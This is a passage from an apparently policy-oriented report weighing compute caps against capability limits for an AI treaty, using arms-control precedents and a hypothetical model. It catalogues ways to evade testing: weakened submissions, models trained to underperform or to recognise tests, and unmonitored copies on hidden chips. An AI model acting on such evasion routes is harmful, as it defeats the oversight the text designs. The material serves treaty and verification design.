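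Algorithmic progress gradually removes the advantage this evidence gives compute limits. If the FLOP needed for a dangerous ability falls by a factor of three each year, a violator can make up for even the 69% slowdown in about 13 months. A run that takes 1,000 H100s today would need 100 after about two years, and after less than four years it would fit on the 16 that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored. With sixfold yearly progress, it would fit on 16 after a little over two years.

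Physical evidence favours compute limits as long as a dangerous model needs thousands of chips. Once it needs only a few dozen, inspectors under either limit would rely mainly on informants and intelligence. A compute cap would still have one advantage, because the parties could watch the required training run shrink and prepare for the loss of physical evidence, whereas a party could weaken the tests for a capability limit from the first day.

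| Limit | Move | Countermeasure | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Divide one project into several runs | Count all training of a model and its ancestors together | Small unreported runs and false records of ancestry |
| Compute | Keep improving an old model | Separate cap on post-training | Small amounts of training can add specific skills |
| Compute | Learn from a stronger model | Lower cap for such models, with checks on training data | Secret teachers and AI-written public text |
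| Compute | Move work to inference | Convert extra inference into training FLOP | Rough conversion rates and close monitoring of use |
| Compute | Label research as customer service | Random audits that trace outputs | Reviewers may not recognise the research |
| Capability | Present a weakened version | Fingerprint the weights and train the model before testing | Hidden copies and abilities that testers can't restore |
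| Capability | Prepare for the known test | Secret, changing and realistic questions | Models that recognise tests in general |
| Capability | Withhold a stronger version | Right to demand saved copies, backed by chip records | Versions made with little compute |
| Capability | Stop just below the limit and add the ability later | Further training during the test, plus a safety margin | Developers may train the model better than testers can |

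## What did arms control treaties do when they faced the same choice?

Since at least the 1970s, arms negotiators have had to choose between limiting an ability and limiting the equipment behind it. They usually feared an ability, such as shooting down nuclear missiles or making a bomb quickly, but they could enforce limits only on what the other side could see, count or measure. They tried different ways of converting abilities into measurable limits for missile defence, nuclear tests and uranium enrichment, and governments argued about the conversion each time.

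### Missile defence and the word "capabilities"

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972. Each wanted to be sure its nuclear missiles could get through, so the treaty allowed only small defences against them. Most of its limits were simple counts. Each side could defend two areas, with no more than 100 interceptor missiles and 100 launchers in each. A 1974 protocol reduced the number of areas to one.

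Limiting the number of interceptors would achieve little if a country could upgrade its anti-aircraft missiles to do the same job. Article VI of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* therefore forbade the parties from giving other missiles, launchers or radars "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles", or testing them "in an ABM mode". This was a capability limit, but the treaty defined neither phrase. It also provided for no inspectors, so each side had to rely on its own satellites and other sensors.

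The parties added a hardware limit for radars. The *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) define a radar's potential as its mean emitted power in watts times its antenna area in square metres. Outside permitted sites, neither side could deploy a phased-array radar (one that steers its beam electronically) with a potential above three million. A radar with 100 kilowatts and 30 square metres reaches that limit, as does one with 30 kilowatts and 100 square metres. A FLOP cap is similar because a developer can use fewer chips for longer and reach the same total.

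The rule exempted radars that track objects in space, although similar equipment can also help guide interceptors. In the 1980s, the United States discovered a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which the Soviet government said was for tracking objects in space. Its purpose was open to argument for years, but its location was not disputed, and American officials judged it by a different rule, which required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the country and face outward. The Krasnoyarsk radar was more than 450 miles from the nearest border and didn't face that border, according to *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a press report. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site* reported that US officials considered it Moscow's most certain treaty violation of the past decade. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the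 radar.

In 1978 the parties made the testing rule more precise through an *Agreed Statement* of the Standing Consultative Commission, the body that handled questions about the treaty. The statement lists the events that count as testing in an ABM mode. One is a radar tracking a strategic missile while guiding an interceptor towards it, whether or not the interceptor hits. A strategic missile passing through a radar's field of view doesn't count. The other side had a reasonable chance of observing the listed events, and a country couldn't exempt a weapon from the rule by pointing out that its test had failed.

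### Four years of argument over speed

The capability clause caused more trouble in the 1990s. After Iraq fired dozens of short-range Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted better defences against such missiles. More advanced versions of these defences might also have some ability to stop long-range Russian missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* describes the negotiations that followed.

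The United States proposed that a system count as an ABM system only if it had demonstrated that it could destroy a target travelling faster than 5 kilometres per second. That was about the top speed of China's CSS-2, a medium-range missile, while modern strategic missiles reach at least 7. Russia wanted to lower the target speed to 3 kilometres per second and also count any interceptor that had itself flown faster than that in a test. Russia rejected the word "demonstrated" because an interceptor might be able to hit Russian missiles even if nobody had tested it against one.

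The speed limits mattered because they determined which weapons would be allowed. The US Army's planned interceptor flew at about 2.8 kilometres per second, just inside Russia's limit, but two options for the Navy would have flown at 4 to 4.8 kilometres per second.

In September 1997, the two sides agreed on two rules. Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997), a system is "deemed" not to have the forbidden capability if its interceptors stay at or below 3 kilometres per second in tests and its targets at or below 5, with a target range of no more than 3,500 kilometres. The Commission's *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) covers faster interceptors, which were the disputed cases. It sets the same limits on targets and bans space-based interceptors, but it doesn't define when a faster interceptor has the forbidden capability, so each country would have judged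 its own.

Even that compromise never entered into force. The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would leave the ABM Treaty, and left in June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

An AI treaty could copy the safe harbour, under which a model that stays within certain measured limits is presumed to lack a forbidden ability. Drafters should be more careful about copying the American insistence on demonstrated capability. A general would hesitate to rely on an interceptor that had never been tested against a fast target, and such tests are hard to hide. But an AI developer can test a model in private or avoid the decisive test. The talks also took almost four years. If the FLOP needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it would fall more than fiftyfold in that time.

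### Measuring nuclear tests from thousands of kilometres away

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It caps underground nuclear weapon tests at a yield of 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT. Neither country ratified it for many years, but both said in 1976 that they would observe the limit, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

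The yield of a test is hard to observe directly from another country. An underground explosion shakes the ground, however, and distant instruments can record the waves that travel through the Earth. Seismologists express their strength as a magnitude, m, on a logarithmic scale. For the Shagan River test site in Kazakhstan, one later calibration gives:

m = 4.48 + 0.79 × log₁₀(Y)

Y is the yield in kilotons. A 150-kiloton test should produce a magnitude, m, of about 6.2. Because the scale is logarithmic, an error of only 0.24 too high in m doubles the estimated yield.

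The constant 4.48 depends on the rock at the site and along the path of the waves. American analysts knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada, but the rock there absorbs more of the energy than the rock beneath Shagan River, so the same explosion produces a stronger distant signal in Kazakhstan. An analyst who used a Nevada formula with a constant 0.24 lower would mistake a lawful 150-kiloton Soviet test for an illegal 300-kiloton one.

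The US government began correcting for this in 1977. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, published by the Heritage Foundation, accuses the Carter administration of changing its calculations to avoid challenging Moscow, and says that tests which had appeared to be around 300 kilotons suddenly complied with the treaty. The Reagan administration later charged the Soviet Union with a "likely" violation. *NSDD 161*, a presidential directive, upheld the charge on evidence from 1984 while admitting uncertainties in verification.

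The physicists Evernden and Marsh (1987) argued in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* that the charges were wrong because analysts still hadn't properly accounted for differences between the test sites. This explanation fits the physics better than Heritage's. A correction that suits a government can still be right, but outsiders had little independent information to check this one.

The negotiators had foreseen the problem. The treaty's original protocol required the parties to exchange data on the density of the rock, its water content and the depth of the water table, all of which affect the signal. But they didn't have to exchange the data until they ratified the treaty. American opponents of ratification could therefore object that the yields were uncertain, even though ratifying the treaty would have given them data that reduced the uncertainty.

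### The joint experiment of 1988

In 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. The scientists used seismic instruments and a more direct method, which measures how fast the shock wave travels through the surrounding rock. Engineers place a cable in a hole near the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable from one end. The speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield.

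Seismologists could check the formula they used to estimate yields from a distance against a yield that both sides had measured on site. The Soviet Union also disclosed the yields of five earlier tests. New protocols followed in June 1990. The treaty's protocol included rules for the direct method and seismic monitoring of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The treaty entered into force that December, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment's success for the ratification.

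In a history of these negotiations, van der Vink and Paine accuse test ban opponents of misrepresenting ordinary uncertainty in seismic methods as a fatal flaw. Opponents of an AI agreement could do the same with the 30% error the European Commission allows in FLOP estimates, or with the uncertainty in evaluations, which is often larger and harder to quantify.

According to an encyclopedia article, *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, the parties to the test ban also agreed not to treat one or two slight, unintended breaches a year as a violation, though either side could ask for consultations. A compute cap could use a similar rule, since the example model that exceeded 10^25 FLOP by 3.5% would probably be no more dangerous than a model just below the cap. But the rule would have to cover only slight breaches, because a single run far above the cap could produce a model that its developer keeps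 and copies.

### Turning a year into centrifuges

In negotiating the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six major powers, American negotiators started with a limit on capability. They wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough material for one nuclear weapon, which would give other governments time to detect the attempt and respond. The time needed is called the *breakout time*. Before the deal, it was estimated at two to three months, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank.

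Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear chain reaction, and a weapon typically needs 90% or more. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas, and engineers measure their effort in separative work units. In a simplified form, the breakout time in months is:

T = 12 × W / (N × s)

W is the work needed for one weapon, N is the number of centrifuges, and s is the work each does in a year. The Washington Institute puts W at about 5,000 units when starting from natural uranium. The United States rated Iran's basic centrifuge, the IR-1, at 0.9 to 1.0 units a year. The deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium with 5,060 IR-1s, which gives a breakout time of about 12 to 13 months.

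Iran rated the same machine at only 0.66 units. At that rating, 5,060 centrifuges would take 18 months, and Iran could have had about 7,600 and still needed a year. The two sides could agree on the formula and still differ by about 2,500 centrifuges.

Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* gives 6.8 months for the 9,000 centrifuges Iran was running in October 2015. That is longer than the two to three months usually quoted because it leaves out the uranium Iran had already enriched. Most of the work goes into the early stages, so even fuel for an ordinary power reactor is well on the way to weapon material. The standard formula for separative work gives these approximate figures, if Iran has enough of each starting material and each IR-1 does one unit a year:

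| Uranium-235 in the starting material | Work left for one weapon | Time with 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 5,000 units | 12 months |
| 3.67% | 1,460 units | 3.5 months |
| 19.75% | 290 units | 3 weeks |

The deal therefore had to limit Iran's enriched uranium as well as its centrifuges. Iran had to stop enriching above 3.67% and reduce its stock of uranium gas at that level to 300 kilograms. One weapon would take about 1,240 kilograms of such gas, so Iran could keep about a quarter of that amount. Using this stock would shorten the breakout time to about ten months in this simple calculation. The official estimate of at least a year presumably allowed for less efficient centrifuges or delays in setting them up.

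The type of centrifuge also mattered. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* says newer models do an estimated 3 to 5 units a year. With 5,060 of those, Iran could have produced the material from natural uranium in about two and a half to four months. The deal therefore restricted research on advanced centrifuges and their installation, as well as the number of centrifuges Iran could run.

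### What the one-year estimate left out

Critics attacked the assumptions behind the one-year breakout estimate. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) objected that it assumed Iran would expel inspectors and race for a bomb, yet start up no additional centrifuges for a year. The political scientist Alan Kuperman called the assumption about centrifuges "laughable", because Iran could keep about 14,000 more, mainly for spare parts. Brookings' *Iranian Breakout Timelines in a Comprehensive Deal* agrees that Iran would use them, but argues that installing and balancing thousands of centrifuges takes considerable time.

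By this formula, breakout would take about three months if all 19,000 centrifuges started at once, seven if Iran could add 1,000 a month, and about twelve if it added none. The dispute was therefore about how quickly technicians could work, which is much harder to verify than the number of centrifuges. An AI agreement that let a country keep disconnected chips would raise the same question of how quickly they could be reconnected.

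Iran might also have avoided the declared sites altogether. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Visualizing Centrifuge Limits Under Iran Deal* reports that some experts worried more about secret facilities, and thought Iran was unlikely to start a crisis by racing to make a single weapon in view of inspectors. The Washington Institute describes a mixed route, in which Iran would partly enrich uranium at a known plant and finish at a smaller hidden one.

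The deal ended because the United States no longer wanted it, not because of any of these arguments. President Trump withdrew in May 2018, although international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was observing the main limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019.

### Why AI has no equivalent of separative work

Producing 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium-235 from the same starting material will take about as much separative work in 2035 as it did in 2015. AI has no fixed quantity like this, because better methods keep lowering the FLOP needed to reach a given capability.

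If the work needed for a weapon had fallen by a factor of three each year, as in the slowest of the earlier estimates of algorithmic progress, Iran's breakout time with 5,060 centrifuges would have dropped to four months after one year and 40 days after two. To keep it at a year, negotiators would have had to cut the centrifuges to about 1,700 and then to 560. They would also have needed to know about every improvement in advance.

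More efficient centrifuges are the closest nuclear parallel to better algorithms, but Iran had to build and install them. Inspectors can count new centrifuges, and an agreement can limit them by type. A better training method is only code, and it works on chips that inspectors have already counted.

An AI version of the 1988 experiment would also give only a temporary answer, because AI methods can improve, while the rock at Shagan River stayed the same. If the two sides jointly measured how much compute it took to match a reference model, their figure would be out of date as soon as either found a better method.

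Disputes arose in the earlier cases even though the physics was stable. American experts and officials argued about Soviet yields for more than a decade, and negotiators never agreed on when a fast interceptor had the forbidden capability. Physics did provide a way to settle the argument about yields once both sides were prepared to cooperate.

In War on the Rocks, Daley identifies two further limits to the comparison. Some Cold War agreements worked because both sides accepted that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. An AI race might instead give the winner a lasting monopoly, in which case the leader would have little reason to accept restraint.

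The other limit is how easily inspectors can tell forbidden work from permitted work. Daley cites the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise, but a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of international verification, partly for this reason and partly because of disputes over trade secrets, biodefence and export controls. Large data centres are as visible as silos, but like fermenters they can do permitted and forbidden work with the same equipment.

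### Seven inspections or three

Even when the physics is good, governments have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans asked to inspect the sites of at least seven suspicious events a year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept no more than three inspections, partly because his government saw them as an opportunity to spy.

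An earlier American briefing paper, *Current Status Geneva Test Ban Negotiations*, had rejected an inspection quota "based on a purely political decision". But the number of inspections the United States sought fell from 20 in 1960 to seven by February 1963, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* reports that even officials within the Kennedy administration disagreed about how many were necessary.

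Scientists couldn't settle the number of inspections by calculation alone. Suppose there are 70 unexplained events in a year, ten of them are secret tests, and inspectors pick sites at random. Three inspections would have a 38% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 68% chance. Whether either chance is high enough depends on how much harm a missed test would do and how much spying a government will tolerate.

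In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, looked for a way around the deadlock. About 73% of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets. He suggested 15 inspections over five years anywhere in the Soviet Union, with no more than four in any one year, plus ten in the Kuriles, with no more than three in any one year. Khrushchev could then say he had kept his average of three a year for the country as a whole, while the Americans could carry out up to seven in a single year.

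Negotiators of an AI agreement could similarly allow many inspections at commercial data centres and few at sites that do military work. That would help only if the risk of cheating were also concentrated at the less sensitive sites, as the earthquakes were. A government hiding a training run would probably choose a military site.

Wiesner's idea didn't rescue the talks. On 15 July, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections and said he would permit none, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The American and British envoys replied that they would accept a ban without inspections on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The treaty signed that August banned those tests and left underground tests legal. Negotiators of an AI agreement who can't agree on inspections could similarly limit only the training runs large enough to see from space.

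## Can one agreement use both kinds of limit?

The Iran deal's aim was stated as an ability (a one-year breakout time), and its rules were stated as limits on equipment. An AI agreement could similarly state its aim in terms of capability and its rules in terms of compute. Alternatively, inspectors could use compute to decide which models to test, or the start of a compute limit could depend on test results.

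An imagined model, Kestrel, illustrates how each arrangement would work. It has 200 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 25 trillion tokens. This took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 87 days on 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. The parties fear models that can break into well-defended computers unaided, so they have set the limit at success in 10% of attempts. Testers from the developer's country saw Kestrel succeed in 8 of 100 attempts, while testers from the rival country, who had better software, saw it succeed in 14 of 100. A true rate of exactly 10% could easily produce either result. The developer has also trained a smaller model, Kestrel Mini, on Kestrel's outputs. Mini is just as good at break-ins, but training it took only 10^24 FLOP.

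### Compute as a filter

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, recommends using a compute threshold to decide which models deserve closer scrutiny. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler similarly called such a threshold an "initial filter" in 2024.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty of this kind. If its threshold were 10^25 FLOP, Kestrel's developer would know before training that the model would exceed it. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a domestic version in June 2026. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), outside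 testers would check models above a compute threshold for dangers in four areas: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block a model's deployment.

A filter only triggers testing, so drafters can set it lower than a cap. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed start regulating at between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP. The bottom of that range is impractical because sixteen H100s could train a model with 10^21 FLOP in under two days, and inspectors would have far more models than they could test well.

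A filter at 10^25 misses Kestrel Mini. The treaty could give each party the right to demand tests of a few smaller models a year, much as the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a quota of inspections for suspicious earthquakes. A rival could use this right to have Mini tested if the developer released it or an employee reported it. The right would be useless against a model that nobody outside the company had heard of.

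Whether Kestrel can be sold after the disputed test depends on who has the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues contrast the researcher Luca Righetti, who assumes that policymakers must show that a model is dangerous, with Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". Results of 8% and 14% could not prove that Kestrel is dangerous or that it is safe, so it would go on sale under Righetti's assumption and stay off the market under Miotti and Wasil's.

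Without an outside authority, the developer decides whether to release a model. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI released Astra even though Apollo Research's alignment tests of it were inconclusive. She adds that OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. A treaty that also bound the competitor would weaken that excuse.

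If the parties can't agree to revise the filter, it will catch too many models and still miss some capable ones. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that the compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year until 2024, and that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. If both trends continued for two years, developers would be using 16 to 25 times as much compute, so a filter meant for a few leading models would catch many ordinary ones. Meanwhile, a model as capable as Kestrel would need only about 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP and would escape testing. Heim and Koessler suggested revising thresholds as often as every couple of months, which a regulator could do more easily than a group of governments.

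### Capability as the trigger for a compute limit

An agreement could instead leave compute unrestricted until a test reveals a dangerous ability. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett (2023) described an early scheme in which developers pause when a model fails an evaluation and resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds. In one version, a single auditor tests several companies' models, and all the companies pause if any model fails.

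Newer proposals mostly aim to slow AI research that AI systems carry out themselves. In the Institute for Progress's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues describe a plan in which the government would define levels at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one of these levels, incentives would encourage it to move resources to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. The writers aren't certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, so for now they recommend only preparing for it.

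Amodei went further in November, proposing principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Under one of them, the government could block a model's training or deployment when its capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Critics want stricter limits, including Representative Greg Casar, whom Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes as wanting to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei considers a pause or a ban infeasible and undesirable.

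In the LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) proposes that companies commit at least 25% of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and more after that. The 25% comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of a plant's capital costs. The 205 comes from comparing the Chernobyl disaster, which caused $700 billion in damage, with an attack that ptd considers the most damaging use of AI so far, which caused $3 billion to $6 billion. The best public model then scored 169. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points, which puts a Chernobyl-sized disaster seven or eight doublings away, at a score of 203 to 208.

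ptd admits that this is heavily simplified and that 25% isn't enough, but thinks a modest commitment could prepare institutions for a stricter one. It might also take effect late. ptd says 5 points used to correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds and time horizons double every 4.2 months, models would reach 205 in about two and a half years.

Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each company, with access similar to an employee's, to find out when a model crosses a trigger. Anthropic already works with such evaluators, and OpenAI has agreed to at least some form of the arrangement, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. Evaluators could test copies of Kestrel during its 87 days of training rather than wait for the developer to submit a finished version. They could also look for signs that staff had trained it to do badly on tests. The AI Futures Project suggests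 having AI auditors search a company's research for such training. It expects the United States and China to have more trouble agreeing on auditors than a single government would.

Suppose the evaluators decide that Kestrel has crossed the trigger, and its developer must cut capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20%. The company owns 100,000 H100s and wants to train a successor with ten times Kestrel's FLOP. If it used all its capabilities research chips for the run, training would take about 130 days without the restriction and 434 days with it.

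That delay depends on what counts as research. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather restrict some harmless work than allow useful capabilities research, and they would largely ignore activities that use little compute. Ignoring those activities is sensible when measuring a company's total compute, but a small experiment can still produce a valuable algorithm.

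It also depends on where the compute for safety comes from. If the rule sets only a minimum safety share, a company can take the chips it uses to serve customers and continue its research at full speed. Such a rule may still reduce risk substantially. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a laboratory under a regulator that limits both the loss to customers and the delay to new capabilities. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, taking safety compute from customers, mostly early on, reduced the chance to 51%. The best rule tested that also cut research did at most one percentage point better. These figures illustrate a trade-off and are not forecasts, because nobody knows how much a given amount of compute improves safety. Gan also found that committing to fixed shares in advance loses little, unless safety research also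 improves capabilities. The AI Futures Project expects that it will, and assumes that a 25% safety share would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute devoted to them directly.

Amodei also proposes making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve its successors, and Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. If Kestrel finished training on 1 January, its developer could use it for this research from 15 January under Anthropic's trial, from a date between 2 March and 1 April under Amodei's proposal, and from 1 October under the nine-month rule. The nine-month rule requires no capability test, and its number never needs updating because the cutoff date moves forward each day.

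Whether a capability trigger catches Kestrel Mini depends on who trains it. Evaluators inside Kestrel's developer would probably find it, but a start-up with no evaluators could train the same model unnoticed. Governments can't place evaluators in every company that owns a few hundred chips, so they would need a rule about which companies to cover, probably based on compute or spending. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, reserves its full licensing scheme for companies with very large revenue and AI spending, according to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. A threshold of this kind would again miss Kestrel Mini if a company below it trained the model.

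A disputed test helps the developer, because the compute limit doesn't begin until the trigger has been crossed. The AI Futures Project has a method for a related problem, which combines several assessors' estimates of a company's risk into a weighted average. If the two teams' results were combined this way with equal weights, Kestrel would score 11% and cross the 10% trigger, but if the home team had 70% of the weight, Kestrel would score 9.8% and stay below it. The parties would have to fix the weights before either knew whose model came first.

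Deadlock over the number does less harm once a restriction has begun, because the restriction stays in force until everyone agrees to relax it. If the parties deadlock before the restriction begins, they may be left with a trigger based on benchmarks on which every leading model already gets top scores.

### Capability as the purpose, compute as the rule

In the remaining design, the treaty states that its purpose is to prevent a particular ability, but it enforces a compute limit. A technical body tests models to check whether the limit is still low enough. MIRI's team reasons similarly when it says it would prefer to limit capabilities but proposes a FLOP cap.

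The AI Futures Project's main domestic proposal also works like this, with shares of compute in place of a FLOP total. Companies would use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, and the government would adjust both figures as it measured capabilities. Companies would have to publish the results and most of the code from their safety research. This would discourage them from disguising capabilities research as safety work, because their competitors would benefit too. The safety share would start at about 5% while regulators learn whether this works.

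The remaining 5% would be 5,000 chips for Kestrel's developer, and training the successor on them would take almost five years. But a company that triples its number of chips can triple its research compute without breaking the rule, so the shares need revising as well.

Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, training Kestrel is legal. Testers examine it afterwards, and their results affect the next cap. If Kestrel has the forbidden ability at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the cap is too high. The dispute between 8% and 14% then matters less than in the other designs, because the cap still applies to every new model while the panel argues. But Kestrel already exists, so the agreement would still need a temporary hold on its weights.

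A rule stated in compute is also harder to misuse against one company. The AI Futures Project notes that a compute-based slowdown applies to all leading companies equally, while a hostile government could pressure assessors to find one company's models too risky. The same danger exists between states.

Once testers discover what Kestrel Mini can do, the parties could forbid training on Kestrel's outputs and leave the compute cap alone, because Mini learned its skill from Kestrel. Lowering the cap below 10^24 FLOP would ban many harmless models along with Mini. The parties would have to lower it if someone reached the same ability at 10^24 FLOP without a stronger model to learn from.

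### Who changes the number?

The simplest way to revise a compute threshold is to hold a regular conference. Miotti and Wasil proposed that the parties to their treaty meet in Geneva at least once a year to review its threshold. But if a change requires every party's consent, any party can veto it.

Legislators usually delegate the decision. Scholefield and colleagues note that the EU AI Act gives it to the EU's AI Office, and that Biden's executive order gave it to the Secretary of Commerce. Delegating is faster, but people who distrust the official will also distrust the threshold. An early critic of the FRONTIER Act objected that the regulator could change the law's thresholds. thezvi replies that a law can't both rule out ever restricting open models and deal with catastrophic risks from them. Rival states would have even more reason to worry about who held the power, since any official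 would come from a particular country.

An agreement can avoid both problems with a cap that falls on a schedule unless all the main parties agree to suspend the cut. If the cap started at 10^26 FLOP and fell to a third of its previous level each year, it would be just high enough for Kestrel after one year, at 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and too low after two.

Test results could change how fast the compute cap falls. If testers confirmed a forbidden ability in a model below the cap, a larger cut would follow immediately. If the best methods turned out to be improving slowly, the parties could suspend the next cut. But the country with weaker AI companies might want to hold back the other, and so refuse to suspend a cut that wasn't needed. A fixed yearly factor would at least limit how much it could gain by refusing, and both sides would know the factor before they signed.

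### Why a rule about safeguards still needs chip records

Lifland gives two arguments that the parties couldn't avoid most chip inspections by regulating safeguards instead of compute. Under such an agreement, developers could use any amount of compute if they secured the weights and monitored what their models did.

A rule that requires safeguards needs a consequence for developers who lack them. Usually, they must stop training large models until they comply. Inspectors can't confirm that training has stopped unless they know what all the developer's data centres are doing. Even a developer that has the safeguards may not use them everywhere. It could monitor Kestrel carefully on the chips that inspectors know about and run an unmonitored copy on others.

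The number of unmonitored chips could be small. Kestrel takes about 4 × 10^11 FLOP to produce a token. At 10% utilisation, 1,000 hidden H100s could generate 250,000 tokens a second, enough to run 5,000 copies of the model at 50 tokens a second each. Those copies could do forbidden research continuously while the declared data centres passed every inspection.

The same goes for waiting periods, since inspectors would have to check that nobody was using Kestrel for research before its date. Lifland concludes, with medium confidence, that nearly all proposals for slowing AI require auditors to verify both how many chips a company has and what it uses them for.

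His argument is convincing for rules about training and internal use, but it doesn't apply to a rule that covers only public release. Anyone can test a model that is on sale, so a rival government can find out whether it helps with cyberattacks without knowing how many chips the developer owns.

### A state that accepts tests but refuses chip inspection

Some governments may accept that distinction and agree to tests alone. China is a plausible case because developers there must already register most new public-facing models with the government and pass a battery of tests before release (Chan, 2026, *China is scared of AI*). The tests mainly concern political and social risks, but MacCarthy thinks officials could easily adapt the system to safety (2026, *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*). Neither author suggests that China would let foreigners run the tests, and allowing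 inspections of its chips would be a much larger concession.

Suppose a state lets foreign testers examine its models but won't show them its chips.

| Design | What other states could check | What the state could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Compute filter | Any model it releases or submits | The FLOP total that decides whether it must submit a model |
| Capability trigger | Whether a submitted model crosses the trigger | Whether it then cuts its research compute |
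| Adjustable compute cap | Whether it has sites large enough for satellites to find | Runs at smaller sites, and what the large sites are doing |

In the first row, the other parties could drop the filter and test every model the state releases. That would reduce the risk of criminals getting a dangerous model from a company. But it wouldn't stop a government from keeping Kestrel for its own hackers, or from submitting a weakened copy and using the original.

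In September, David Sacks, who was then advising Trump on AI, said it would be impossible to verify whether China honoured any commitment on AI, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). This overstates the difficulty for a rule about released models, but is close to true for limits on training and research if inspectors can't see the chips.

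The other parties should therefore offer such a state only a similar rule on release, since that is all they can check in return. If they also limited their own research, they would be relying on their lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted alone. A one-sided slowdown could use some of that time, but it couldn't continue indefinitely. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that a workable pact needs shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, but not trust. Tests could supply the warning signs, but the brakes wouldn't be enforceable without chip inspection.

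### A model clause

If a state refuses chip inspection, a compute filter is the most useful design because its rule on released models can still apply. Among states that accept inspection, an adjustable compute cap works best. It still binds everyone while a test is in dispute, and it tightens by default if negotiators can't agree. The cap also needs a filter to select models for testing and a temporary hold on models in doubt.

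> The parties shall prevent the development of models that can take full control of a well-defended computer unaided, as the technical annex defines that ability. To this end, no party may allow a model's total training compute, including that of the models it descends from, to exceed 10^26 FLOP. This limit falls by two-thirds each year unless all the main parties agree to suspend the reduction. Inspectors may examine the use of AI chips at any site with more than 16 H100-equivalents. They may test any model trained with 10^24 FLOP or more, and each party may demand tests of three smaller models a year. If testers cannot rule out the forbidden ability, the developer shall seal the weights until a joint panel clears the model. If a model below the limit has the ability, the limit falls below that model's total training compute. If the model learned the ability from another model, the parties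 shall instead forbid training on the other model's outputs.

The clause is weakest against chips that inspectors haven't found. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could train another Kestrel Mini in 29 days, and no party would demand a test of a model it didn't know existed.

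## Which institutions could verify each kind of limit?

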